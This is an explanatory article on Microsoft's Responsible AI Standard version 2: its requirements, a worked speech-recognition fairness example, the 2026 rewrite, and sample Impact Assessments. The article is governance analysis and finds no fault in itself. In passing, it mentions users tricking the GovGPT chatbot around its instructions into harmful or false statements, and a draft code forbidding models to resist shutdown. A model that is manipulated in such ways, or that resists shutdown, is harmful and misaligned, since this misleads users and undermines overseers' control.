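# Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, version 2: its requirements, its Impact Assessment and whether it binds

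## Where the Standard came from and what Microsoft published in June 2022

The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard is a set of internal rules that product teams must follow when they build AI systems. It turns six broad principles, including fairness and transparency, into steps teams can carry out and document. Microsoft circulated a first version among its staff in autumn 2019. It published the second on 21 June 2022, along with the form on which teams record whom a system could affect and how. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had re-engineered the Standard, so the 2022 text shows the rules as they stood when it was published.

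### From advisory committee to first version

The Standard grew out of the Aether Committee, a group of Microsoft specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy that advises the company's leadership. Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who has chaired the committee, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith, in 2016, and it began work in 2017, according to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website. An undated Microsoft chronology dates the launch to 2017.

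During that first year, an Aether working group proposed criteria for deciding when an AI application is "sensitive" and needs special review before deployment. An application qualified if its use or misuse could cause significant physical or psychological injury, affect a person's legal position or life opportunities (such as access to credit, schooling, work or housing), or threaten human rights. The criteria have barely changed since and define a Sensitive Use in the 2022 documents. The reviews could lead Microsoft to turn down business. Microsoft (2021) described refusing a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body and dashboard cameras, a use the company had already ruled out in 2018.

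The six principles came in January 2018, in Smith and Shum's *The Future Computed* (2018), a book on AI's role in society with a foreword by Brad Smith and Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI and research group. They developed from an earlier set that the company had drawn up in 2016. Microsoft, in *Responsible AI*, defines each in a line or two:

- **Fairness:** AI systems should treat all people equitably.
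- **Reliability and safety:** they should work well in different conditions, including ones nobody originally intended them for.
- **Privacy and security:** they should be secure and respect privacy by design.
- **Inclusiveness:** they should empower people of all backgrounds and abilities.
- **Transparency:** people should correctly understand what the systems can do.
- **Accountability:** people should answer for AI systems and remain in control of them.

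An engineer could agree with all six and still not know what to test, or how good a result was good enough.

The Office of Responsible AI, which Aether helped to form in 2019, became responsible for answering such questions. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, took charge of it that July. In ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, she described it as the "governance complement" to Aether's advice. According to Microsoft's 2020 fact sheet *Our approach to responsible AI*, the Office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to apply them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. The Office took over the Sensitive Use reviews from Aether. Microsoft processed more than 200 of them between July 2019 and January 2021.

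Version 1 of the Standard followed within months of the Office's creation, and Microsoft piloted it in ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Microsoft reported that the pilot teams liked the examples of how problems can arise but struggled with how open-ended the Standard's questions were. It said they wanted concrete requirements and criteria, more tools and templates, and a closer fit with the way they already developed software. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a mandatory course that covered the Standard.

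### Writing version 2

Microsoft was previewing version 2 to employees in January 2021, 17 months before releasing it to the public. In the post announcing the release, Microsoft said the writing had taken a year, but in the introduction to the Standard, Microsoft (2022) described a "multi-year effort", which presumably includes the work on version 1.

The core working group had more than 30 members, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers. In a reference guide issued after the release, Microsoft listed the research they had drawn on. The Standard's layered structure is based partly on a 2020 report by a German group on putting AI ethics into operation. Many requirements began as items on a fairness checklist that Michael Madaio and colleagues had designed with AI practitioners. Two further studies had shown that intuitions about what data scientists and lay users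 find intelligible can be wrong, so the drafters required teams to test whether people can interpret a system's behaviour rather than settle for a written explanation. The group also followed the European Union's proposed AI Act as it developed.

Microsoft also drew on experience with products in writing the Standard, and named three cases: a 2020 study that found racial gaps in speech recognition accuracy, a review of its synthetic-voice service, and its doubts about software that analyses faces.

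### What came out on 21 June 2022, and why

Microsoft released the Standard together with an Impact Assessment template, a guide to completing it and a collection of Transparency Notes. Before starting development, a team uses an Impact Assessment to record a system's uses, the people it may affect, the possible harms and the planned mitigations. The template (Microsoft, 2022) has five parts: system information, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and a summary of impact.

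A Transparency Note is for customers. It describes what one of Microsoft's AI platform services (a service on which other organisations build their own products) can and cannot do. Microsoft said that the Notes fill a gap between marketing material and technical documentation, and traced them to its Sensitive Use reviews, which had taught it that customers need such information to deploy AI responsibly. The first Note covered its face-recognition service. Version 2 made a Note compulsory for every platform service offered to outside customers or partners. It must cover:

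- the system's capabilities and intended uses;
- uses that call for extra care;
- the settings and conditions under which the system works well;
- its limitations, including uses for which nobody designed or tested it;
- evidence of its accuracy, and how far that evidence carries over to uses outside the tests.

Microsoft said it needed the Standard because "our laws are lagging behind" and its product teams could not wait for legislators to tell them what the principles meant in practice. It said it published the Standard to share what it had learned, invite feedback and contribute to wider norms for AI. It pursued the last of these aims in September 2022, when it commented on a draft framework for managing AI risk from the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft (2022) pointed to its template and guide and urged the agency to recommend impact assessments. This reflects self-interest as well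 as public spirit, because a company has little to change if its own procedure becomes the general norm.

### How the document works

The Standard has four layers. The six principles are at the top. Each principle has Goals, which are outcomes that an AI system must achieve, and most Goals have requirements, which are numbered steps that a team must take to achieve them. The lowest layer is recommended tools and practices, which are optional.

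Goal A5, the fifth under accountability, shows how the layers connect. Its intended outcome is that AI systems support informed human oversight and control. Under Requirement A5.4, the team must define how it will evaluate whether the people in charge of a system can do their job in realistic conditions. Recommendation A5.4.1 is to assign user researchers to design that evaluation.

| Principle | Goals | Number of requirements |
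|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1–A5 | 26 |
| Transparency | T1–T3 | 14 |
| Fairness | F1–F3 | 25 |
| Reliability and safety | RS1–RS3 | 22 |
| Privacy and security | PS1–PS2 | none of its own |
| Inclusiveness | I1 | none of its own |

The Standard has 17 Goals and 87 requirements. Nine of the Goals apply to all AI systems, and five apply only to certain kinds. Goal F2, for example, covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare. The three Goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness are each a single sentence that refers the team to another Microsoft policy. Microsoft had separate privacy, security and accessibility rules long before it had an AI standard, so the drafters didn't need to repeat them.

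Many requirements also carry a tag. One marks material for the Impact Assessment, another marks material for the Transparency Note, and a third, "Ongoing Evaluation Checkpoint", marks tests that the team must keep repeating after release.

### What the public copy leaves out

A notice on the last page states that Microsoft edited the document for external release "to remove internal links, references, and examples". Some of the gaps matter to outside readers. Requirement A2.1 requires teams to check their system against the Restricted Uses, which are uses that the Office of Responsible AI has subjected to specific limits, but the public copy doesn't list them. It also omits the privacy, security and accessibility policies on which three Goals wholly depend. One recommendation refers teams to "Analysis Platform" with no link or description. The public copy also doesn't define "AI system",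 although more than half of the Goals apply to all AI systems. The removed examples are the kind of material that the pilot teams had most appreciated in version 1.

In the same notice, Microsoft provides the document "as-is" and tells readers, "You bear the risk of using it." Readers may copy the document for internal reference, and its contents may change without notice. The Impact Assessment template has nearly identical wording. Such terms are routine in corporate publications, but they make clear that Microsoft was giving outsiders a document to consult without making any commitment to them.

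### The Custom Neural Voice review

Of the three cases Microsoft presented as sources of version 2, the synthetic-voice service best shows how a Sensitive Use review can change a product. Custom Neural Voice, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, lets a customer create an artificial voice that sounds nearly identical to a real speaker. *Build a natural custom voice for your brand* (Liao, 2021) reports that earlier methods needed 10,000 or more recorded lines to produce a fluent voice, and that the new one took about a tenth of the effort. An actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines for a talking Bugs Bunny in a Dallas phone shop.

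That ease also made the technology dangerous. In *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*, a lecture given a week after the Standard's release, Horvitz (2022) said Microsoft had found that the technology made new kinds of fraud, impersonation and deception possible, and that the company needed policies to restrict some uses while allowing acceptable ones.

Microsoft responded by requiring customers to apply for access and get its approval before using the service. According to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, the contract terms require customers to obtain the voice actor's consent and make clear to listeners that the voice is synthetic. A code of conduct also banned certain uses. iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* quoted one ban from the launch, on simulating the voice of a politician or government official, even with that person's consent. A later version, Microsoft's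 *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, also forbids unsolicited phone calls and any use that lends authority to financial, health or political content.

The technical safeguard required the actor to record a sentence giving their name and acknowledging that a named company would use the recordings to make a synthetic version of their voice. Software then compared this statement with the training recordings, and the customer could start training only if the voices matched. The check makes it hard to clone a stranger's voice from recordings found online. It doesn't restrict what a customer later makes a legitimately created voice say, so Microsoft relied on the contract and the code for that.

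These controls were in place when the service became generally available in February 2021, 16 months before Microsoft published version 2, and they helped shape the new text. Version 2 reflects some of them. It requires Transparency Notes for platform services, and requirement T3.2 makes teams label AI-generated audio intended for use outside the system. Restricted access was probably the strongest of the controls, but none of the 87 requirements obliges a team to vet its customers. A team may still have to restrict access under requirement A2.1, which makes it follow the rules for any Restricted Use that its system falls under, or A2.2, which makes it follow any extra conditions from a Sensitive Use review. The published text does not spell out either set of conditions, so very different restrictions could comply with it, depending on what the Office of Responsible AI had laid down for Restricted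 Uses and what the reviewers decided.

### How the press received it

Microsoft announced on the same day that it would put similar limits on its facial recognition services and withdraw features that guessed emotion, age or gender from a face. Most reporters focused on these changes. Fortune (2022) led with the halt to sales and mentioned the 27-page Standard several paragraphs later, while SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft restricts access to controversial AI facial recognition technology* (2022) treated the Standard as the reason for the restrictions. Reuters' *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition* (2022) described a wider pattern of cloud companies voluntarily restraining sensitive technologies while American and European lawmakers debated legal limits.

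The emphasis led to at least one misreading. The Standard does not ban tools that infer emotions and personal attributes, but a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as eliminating them. Microsoft retired those features from one service while bringing it into line with the Standard, whose Goal A3 concerns whether a system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve.

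The AI newsletter The Batch focused more on the rules themselves. Its article *Ethical AI 2.0* said that organisations had drafted hundreds of guidelines for AI, but that these were seldom actionable. The Batch applauded Microsoft for making its own guidelines more concrete and was eager to see how the new rules would "play out in practice".

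## What the Standard requires a product team to do

A team's obligations under version 2 depend on the kind of system it is building. The table lists the scope of each of the 17 Goals in the text Microsoft released in 2022 and the number of requirements under each Goal.

| Goal | Subject | Applies to | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Impact assessment | All AI systems | 3 |
| A2 | Oversight of significant adverse impacts | All AI systems | 3 |
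| A3 | Fitness for purpose | All AI systems | 8 |
| A4 | Data governance and management | All AI systems | 5 |
| A5 | Human oversight and control | All AI systems | 7 |
| T1 | Intelligibility for decision making | Systems with outputs intended to inform decisions by or about people | 6 |
| T2 | Communication to stakeholders | All AI systems | 3 |
| T3 | Disclosure of AI interaction | Systems that imitate human interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious; systems that produce or alter images, audio or video that could pass as authentic | 5 |
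| F1 | Quality of service | Systems that may serve some demographic groups worse than others, where Microsoft could remedy this by building them differently | 9 |
| F2 | Allocation of resources and opportunities | Systems that directly affect who gets what in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare | 9 |
| F3 | Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society | 7 |
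| RS1 | Reliability and safety guidance | All AI systems | 9 |
| RS2 | Failures and remediations | All AI systems | 4 |
| RS3 | Monitoring, feedback and evaluation | All AI systems | 9 |
| PS1 | Privacy | Systems under the Microsoft Privacy Standard | 0 |
| PS2 | Security | Systems under the Microsoft Security Policy | 0 |
| I1 | Accessibility | Systems under the Microsoft Accessibility Standards | 0 |

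The last column adds up to 87 requirements, but there are slightly fewer separate duties because RS3.7 repeats A3.7 almost word for word and RS3.8 repeats most of T2.3. Fifty-one of the requirements apply to every AI system. A tool that ranks job applicants would probably fall under T1, F1 and F2 as well, which would bring its total to 75.

The Standard groups its Goals by its six principles rather than by the order of work, so a team has to move back and forth between Goals as it develops its product.

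### Before development starts

The team begins with an Impact Assessment, typically while it is still defining what the product is for (A1.1). It must then submit the completed assessment to reviewers and get all required approvals before development starts (A1.2). Each part of the company identifies these reviewers through its own compliance process, so a system does not automatically go to the Office of Responsible AI.

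At this stage, the team has to check for two kinds of use that bring extra obligations. It compares the system with the Office's list of Restricted Uses and records any match in the Impact Assessment (A2.1).

The team answers prompts in the Impact Assessment template to find out whether it has a Sensitive Use (A2.2). The Standard doesn't define the term, but the three triggers are essentially those that Aether's working group proposed: effects on a person's legal position or life opportunities, significant injury, and threats to human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example of each: a system that prioritises access to healthcare, safety alerts in an industrial workplace, and computer vision in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly.

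A team must report a case to the Office if it meets any one of the triggers. Foreseeable misuse counts, so a harmless intended purpose doesn't exempt a team from review. The Office has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous software.

### Purpose, data and human control

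Under Goal A3, the team must show that its system is fit for purpose. The team first explains how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use (A3.1). Then, for every model in the system, the team documents how well the inputs and output represent the intended concepts, and how far the model is likely to work beyond its training and test data (A3.2).

Software that infers emotion from faces shows why A3.2 matters. The input is a facial expression and the output is a label such as "angry". A model could score almost perfectly for accuracy against human annotators' labels and still be unfit for purpose, because a person's expression may be a poor guide to what they feel.

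The duty continues after release. If new evidence shows that the system does not work for an intended use, the team has three options under A3.7: withdraw that use from its customer materials and tell existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. It must also publish revised documentation.

Goal A4 requires the team to define what data the system needs, given its intended uses, the people it affects and the places where it will operate (A4.1). The team must also set procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, and evaluate every data set against that definition. Goal A4 does not require any action if the data fall short. Two fairness requirements, F1.2 and F2.2, partly fill this gap by obliging the team to collect more data where demographic groups are missing or underrepresented.

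For human oversight, the team names the people who will operate, supervise and troubleshoot the system (A5.1). It designs the interface, alerts and training materials so that these people understand five things (A5.2):

- the system's intended uses;
- how to interact with it effectively;
- how to interpret its behaviour;
- when and how to override or interrupt it;
- how to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

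Microsoft often sells a component that another company builds into its own product. In that case the Microsoft team might not control the interface, and it must instead give the other company guidance on oversight (A5.3).

Goal T1 adds to these duties when a system informs decisions about people. For a loan assessment tool, the team would have to consider the applicant as well as the loan officer. It must test whether both can interpret the relevant outputs "reasonably well" (T1.3), and it has to decide for itself how to measure that.

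### Thresholds and tests

Responsible Release Criteria are thresholds that a team sets for its own system and tests the system against before release. Seven Goals call for them (A3, A5, T1, T3, F1, F2 and RS1). Under A3, for example, the team chooses performance metrics and types of error, and sets criteria for each. The Standard contains no numerical thresholds, so two teams with similar products can hold themselves to very different levels. A common figure would make little sense, though, for systems as different as a spelling checker and a medical imaging tool.

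Goal F3, on stereotyping and demeaning outputs, has an evaluation plan but no release criteria. According to one of its recommendations, methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than methods for reducing differences in service quality. The Standard dates from June 2022, months before chatbots that produce open-ended text reached a mass audience. Without release criteria, the Goal most relevant to how those chatbots describe people was among the least demanding.

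Goal RS1, on reliability, requires the team to identify "operational factors", the conditions that affect how well the system works, and to set an acceptable range for each and an acceptable error rate within those ranges (RS1.3, RS1.4). For speech recognition, background noise is one such factor. Some uses may need stricter limits (RS1.5). For example, a team might accept more errors in voice search than in medical dictation.

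The team then runs its evaluations and documents the results, though missing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. The team has to test human oversight on a near-release version (A5.6), since people can't realistically practise intervening in an early prototype. It decides how often to repeat most of the other tests after release.

### Release and afterwards

By release, the team must have published documentation that lets customers judge whether the system suits their task (T2.2). Other Goals require this documentation to include evidence that the system is fit for each intended use (A3.6), the system's reliability results and any unsupported uses (RS1.9), and what the team has found about differences between demographic groups (F1.9, F2.9).

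It must also prepare for failure. For each predictable failure that is likely to harm someone, the team should design the system to avoid it if possible, and otherwise build a fallback (RS2.2). The people who oversee the system need training in how to resolve the failure. For failures that nobody foresaw, RS2.3 calls for a plan that covers:

- rolling back the whole system;
- switching off individual features;
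- updating the models;
- telling customers, partners and users what has changed.

For each of the first three steps, the team must record how long it may take to reach every place where the system runs. The Standard sets no maximum, so a rollback that takes a month would comply if the team recorded that time, though the reviewers might well object.

Once the system is in use, the team must monitor it and give customers and the public a way to report problems (RS3.1). When customers find a use that the designers didn't plan for, the team must decide whether it can support that use. If it can, it evaluates the use and adds it to the Impact Assessment. If it can't, it lists the use as unsupported (RS3.3). The team must update the Impact Assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage (A1.3). It must also check for Sensitive and Restricted Uses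 at least once a year (A2.3).

### Goal F1 worked through: speech recognition

Goal F1 is a similar quality of service across demographic groups. Speech recognition is a useful example because it helped shape the Standard. In its June 2022 announcement, Microsoft admitted that it had not tested its speech recognition well enough before release, and said that the Standard recorded the pattern it had followed to improve the technology.

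The evidence came from outside the company. In March 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues reported in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* that they had tested five commercial systems on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the excerpt. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A rate of 0.27 means about 27 errors for every 100 words.

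Microsoft's system was the most accurate of the five, but it still made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers:

| Test of Microsoft's system | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview excerpts | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Identical short phrases | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.9 |

The second row covers identical phrases of five to eight words that speakers from both groups happened to use, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain the difference. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems handled pronunciation and rhythm poorly, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech by Black people. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for part of the gap.

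Suppose a team is preparing this system for release under version 2. It has identified Black and white speakers as groups to compare (F1.1), and chosen word error rate as its metric and the interview excerpts as its test data (F1.3). F1.1 also calls for groups defined by a combination of factors. In the study, the error rate averaged over the five systems was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, a difference that a comparison by race alone would hide.

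**Setting the criteria (F1.4).** The team documents the maximum performance gap it will allow between groups, and any minimum performance level it has set for every group. Strictly, only the maximum gap is compulsory, since F1.4 asks for "any" minimum level. The Standard leaves the numbers to the team. In this invented example, the word error rate may be no more than 0.20 for any group and may differ by no more than 0.05 between groups.

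**Evaluating (F1.5).** The result for white speakers, 0.15, is within the limit of 0.20. The result for Black speakers, 0.27, exceeds it by 0.07. The gap between the two groups, 0.12, is more than double the maximum allowed.

**Redesigning (F1.6).** The team must reconsider its training data and methods to improve results for Black speakers and narrow the gap. The study's diagnosis suggests collecting more recordings of Black speakers. Suppose retraining brings the rates to 0.19 and 0.13 (also invented figures). Both groups now meet the minimum level, but the gap of 0.06 is still slightly too large. Closing it further might reduce accuracy elsewhere, and F1.6 states that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". It tells the team to consult a lawyer, presumably because adjusting a system for particular groups can raise questions under discrimination law.

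**Explaining what remains (F1.7).** The team identifies any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap. The Standard's example for speech recognition is background noise, which would be a weak explanation here because the researchers had left out interviews with significant noise. The age of the recordings would not explain much either. Interviews in one North Carolina town were on cassette tapes from 2004, but the five systems also did badly on digital recordings made in Washington, DC, in 2016.

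Dialect is a harder case. Error rates rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. A team could correctly say that dialect accounts for the gap, but treating it as a justifiable factor would excuse the disparity that Goal F1 is meant to reduce. The Standard gives examples of justifiable factors but doesn't define "justifiable", so the team and its reviewers have to decide.

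**Recording and publishing (F1.8, F1.9).** The team documents its results and decides how often to repeat the test. It then tells customers that a gap above its target may remain, which groups the gap affects and which factors the team considers justifiable. For a platform service, this information goes in the Transparency Note. F1.4 to F1.9 do not forbid the team from releasing the system with the gap disclosed.

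Whether a system passes depends heavily on choices the team makes early. If the team had tested the original system on the short phrases and allowed a gap of 0.10, the system would have passed without retraining. F1.4 also lets a team express the maximum gap as a relative difference. Under a rule that no group's error rate may be more than 50% above another's, the original system would have failed on both sets of recordings. The retrained system would have passed on the interviews, with a relative gap of 46%, even though it missed the absolute limit.

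### The 2026 rewrite

Version 2 is no longer current. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and over the next two years issued guidance on newer features such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. It then redesigned the Standard itself in a project involving more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, but kept the six principles.

Microsoft said it made the change partly because AI products have evolved. Developers used to be able to assess a single model, its training data and a defined use. Many products now combine several models with outside tools and data, and their behaviour can change as they run. Law was another reason for the change, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while making it.

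The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI technologies that Microsoft develops and deploys, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications that Microsoft uses, which previously had no separate chapter. Requirements for developers differ between models, platform services and applications.

Core requirements always apply within each of these layers. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying which of its capabilities or uses need further checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents, the most advanced models, or chatbots that hold personal conversations. These chatbots must avoid humanlike behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent, with stronger protections for young people. Microsoft said in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that scenario requirements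 can evolve as capabilities and risks change. Version 2 already had conditional Goals, but it set them out in one fixed document.

A separate draft code of conduct covers how Microsoft's own models behave. For example, it requires them never to resist shutdown (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

Microsoft does not appear to have published the text of the new Standard, and version 2 is the latest that outsiders can read in full. They can see how the company has reorganised its rules, but they cannot tell whether a speech recognition team must still set a maximum gap between groups, or whether it may still excuse a gap by citing "justifiable factors".

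## Completing the Impact Assessment and how it goes wrong

The Impact Assessment is the easiest part of version 2 for outsiders to try. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a blank form in five parts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how to fill it in, mostly through one invented example, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System (HEROS). HEROS predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds and schedule nurses' shifts. Its fictional developers trained it on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and past staffing.

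### Sorting the uses

In part one, system information, the team describes what it is building, why, and where it will release the system. The team writes for reviewers who understand AI in general but know nothing about this system.

The rest of the assessment depends on the last entry in this part, the list of intended uses. Each item on the list states who will use the system, for what purpose and where. Microsoft distinguishes uses from features because one feature can have several uses with different consequences. A face scan, for example, could let employees into an office or help a hotel greet its guests.

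To draw up the list, the team first brainstorms every way someone might use the system, however outlandish, and then sorts the results. The HEROS team comes up with five:

| Possible use | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended | The team is designing and testing for it |
| Administrators schedule work shifts | Intended | The team is designing and testing for it |
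| Staff deny patients treatment because the system predicts a full ward | Unsupported | Foreseeable, but the team is not designing or testing for it |
| Insurers refuse to pay for stays longer than predicted | Unsupported | Foreseeable, but the team is not designing or testing for it |
| Staff hack the system to manipulate nurses' shifts | Misuse | Someone abuses the system |

The categories overlap, because Microsoft's definition of misuse includes using a system to cause harm, which could also describe the insurers' behaviour. The overlap matters little here, since the team must check every use on the list, whatever its category, against the Restricted Uses and the Sensitive Use triggers.

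The HEROS team finds no Restricted Uses but decides that all five are Sensitive Uses, and submits the system for review. The guide doesn't give a reason for each, but the first trigger, on legal position and life opportunities, probably explains most of them. It covers anything that "could affect" the terms on which people get healthcare, insurance or work. Beds and treatment are healthcare, and shifts are arguably a term of employment. Tampering with the shifts could also leave a ward short of nurses and put patients at risk of injury, which is the second trigger. On this reading, a use can count as sensitive even if it is unlikely to cause harm.

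### Finding who could be harmed

The team completes part two once for each intended use. They first assess fitness for purpose by explaining what problem the system solves, how people solve it now, and what evidence would show that the system does better. They then fill in a table of stakeholders, with the possible benefits and harms for each. Microsoft calls this table one of the most important elements of the assessment.

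The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders. Six concern people who deal with the system directly, including its users, the people it makes predictions about, and anyone who might attack it. The other four concern people it affects indirectly, such as relatives, bystanders and communities.

The HEROS example includes arguments a team might have. One member suggests that patients are the end users, and a colleague objects that hospital staff operate the system. The team also separates emergency patients from those with scheduled surgery. Predictions are likely to be less accurate for emergency patients, because their injuries vary more and their medical histories may be missing. The staff treating them may also be under more stress.

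The team's decision to leave out past patients is questionable. The team argues that their data are anonymous and the system can't affect them. But the guide counts "data subjects", the people whose data a system uses, as direct stakeholders, and anonymous medical records can sometimes be traced back to individuals.

A patient with scheduled surgery benefits from knowing roughly how long to arrange childcare for. Two of the possible harms come from prompts based on the Standard's Goals. A wrong prediction could compromise the patient's recovery if HEROS allocates beds without human approval, and staff who misunderstand the prediction might give the patient a bed for too short a time.

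The rest of part two is more structured. The team names the stakeholders and demographic groups that particular Goals require it to consider. It then rates the system on four scales: the readiness of the technology, the complexity of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the environment.

### Failures, misuse and data

In part three, adverse impact, the team records unsupported uses, the system's known limitations, and what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker, or imagining a very negative news story about the product. Its example is software that blocks suspicious websites. A false alarm keeps visitors from a legitimate site, while a missed threat exposes users to malicious content, which may be worse for children. A competitor could also learn how to trigger false alarms. This part ends with the three Sensitive Use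 questions.

Part four, data requirements, has only two questions: what data the system needs, and whether any existing data sets are suitable. The guide adds very little to them. In a later example that shows why they matter, a system trained on British records to predict hospital stays would need retraining with local data before hospitals elsewhere used it.

### From a harm to a mitigation

In part five, the summary of impact, the team lists the harms from the earlier parts in one table. It matches each harm with any Goal whose requirements could reduce it and describes how the team might apply those requirements.

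The guide works through one example of harm in full. Patients from low-income backgrounds may have a history of short hospital stays for financial reasons. HEROS learned from such records, so it may predict short stays for similar patients even when they are seriously ill, which could reduce their access to beds.

Goals F1, on quality of service, and F2, on the allocation of resources and opportunities, both seem to fit. The team chooses F2 because the purpose of HEROS is to allocate healthcare resources.

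A stronger reason for the choice than the one in the guide is that an accurate prediction can still repeat a disadvantage. Suppose a patient needs five days to recover but leaves after three because of the cost. A model trained on many such cases will predict three days for the next similar patient, and if that patient also leaves after three days, the prediction is accurate. A team that only compared accuracy between groups, as it might under F1, would find nothing wrong. Under F2 it would look at the predicted stays and bed allocations themselves, and could see the disadvantage if it compared patients with similar medical needs. The guide doesn't mention that comparison.

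As mitigation, the team will evaluate the data and the system's performance for patients from low-income communities. If it finds disparities in predicted stays or in the allocation of resources, it will reassess the design to minimise them. This is only a plan, and the entry doesn't specify how large a disparity would be too large. The team would have to settle that later, in its Responsible Release Criteria.

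The entry also seems incomplete. Under the guide's own prompts, teams must mitigate harms from a Sensitive Use under Goal A2, with guidance from the Office of Responsible AI. The team has just classified every use of HEROS as sensitive, but the example cites only F2.

To finish, the team marks which of the 17 Goals apply and explains why any others don't. Reviewers then sign the form and confirm that people with different expertise contributed to it.

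### A real form: GovGPT

Microsoft invented the HEROS team, so it has time, a range of expertise and no deadline. A real team in New Zealand completed a form for GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, worked on with Microsoft in 2024. GovGPT answered questions, mainly from businesses, by finding relevant passages on selected government websites and using OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write a reply. Briefings to the responsible minister, published as Callaghan Innovation's *Excerpt from Fortnightly Report to the Minister* (2024), put the work at about 100 person-hours, by a very small team who also had other jobs.

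The agency assessed the pilot using Microsoft's template. It released the assessment, *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, on 14 October 2024 in response to a request under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. Two days later it opened the chatbot to the public, as it announced in *GovGPT pilot available publicly for testing and validation* (Callaghan Innovation, 2024).

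Parts of the form are thoughtful. The team identified people with learning disabilities as a group to consider, and it recognised that users might try to get around the chatbot's instructions. But several answers conflict with one another:

| Subject | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal T1, on outputs that inform decisions | The public may act on the answers, and decisions will be made about users, their families and their businesses | The Goal doesn't apply, because the answers are not advice |
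| Goal T3, on disclosing the use of AI | Not applicable, because the use of AI is obvious | The Goal applies |
| Speech | The upcoming release will support spoken English | GovGPT will not produce audio |
| Quality in different languages | Performance is lower in languages with less data or fewer speakers | "Where possible", non-English speakers will not get a different quality of service |

The T1 conflict would matter most on a Microsoft project, because the answer in part five determines which requirements a team must complete. A "no" there would exempt the team from all six requirements under T1.

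Two of the ratings are also hard to defend. The team rated GovGPT's task "moderately complex", which the template illustrates with software that completes a word or phrase as someone types. The template's example of a complex task is a system that "generates prose based on user input prompts", which is what GovGPT does. The team rated the environment "simple". The template's example of a simple environment is a controlled research setting, but GovGPT was going on a public website where anyone could type anything, in many languages. Elsewhere in the form, the team wrote that it expected malicious users to try to break the system.

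The team answered "no" to all three Sensitive Use triggers, but at least one answer should probably have been "yes" by the standard of the HEROS example, where even shift scheduling counts as sensitive. The first trigger includes social welfare benefits and services. One of the suggested questions on GovGPT's opening page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?", and its sources included a page on starting a business from Work and Income, the national welfare service. In support of the team's answers, GovGPT only repeated public information, mostly for businesses, and couldn't approve or refuse an application. But a wrong answer from GovGPT could still discourage someone from applying for support.

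The template makes it easy for a team to answer "no" to a Sensitive Use question even when the answer is doubtful, because it leaves no space for an explanation. A team that rules out a Goal in part five does have to explain why.

The team listed only one harm in the summary, "Outputs containing biased information". It planned to reduce this by adjusting the chatbot's instructions and eventually improving the source websites. In part three, it had also predicted incorrect or conflicting answers, and warned that users might trick GovGPT into producing harmful or false statements and share them online. Because the team left these problems out of the summary, it didn't match either with a Goal.

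The chatbot's main protection against wrong answers was to warn users. They had to accept terms and conditions before starting, and the team expected them to check every answer against its source. Callaghan Innovation's website told them to consult the relevant ministry before making decisions. These precautions are sensible, but they partly defeat the chatbot's purpose, which was to save people from searching complicated government websites.

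The form is also unfinished. The list of languages is still an "[INSERT]" placeholder, and the "last updated" field and the entire sign-off row are blank. The team listed several features as already existing, so it was still working on the form after development had started. The Standard requires reviewers to have approved the form by then.

This evidence has limits. The released copy may be a draft, and the schedule in Callaghan Innovation's *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project* (2024) dates it only to "2024". The agency withheld the contents of the stakeholder table to protect the free and frank expression of opinions, so the team may have identified more harms there. But the withheld contents would not explain the empty rows in the summary, which have no redaction mark. The form is also not an internal Microsoft assessment, and Microsoft's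 own teams may do better with help from trained colleagues and reviewers. The pilot closed in early 2025, according to Interest.co.nz's *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT*, before the template's yearly update would have been due.

### Does filling in the form change anyone's mind?

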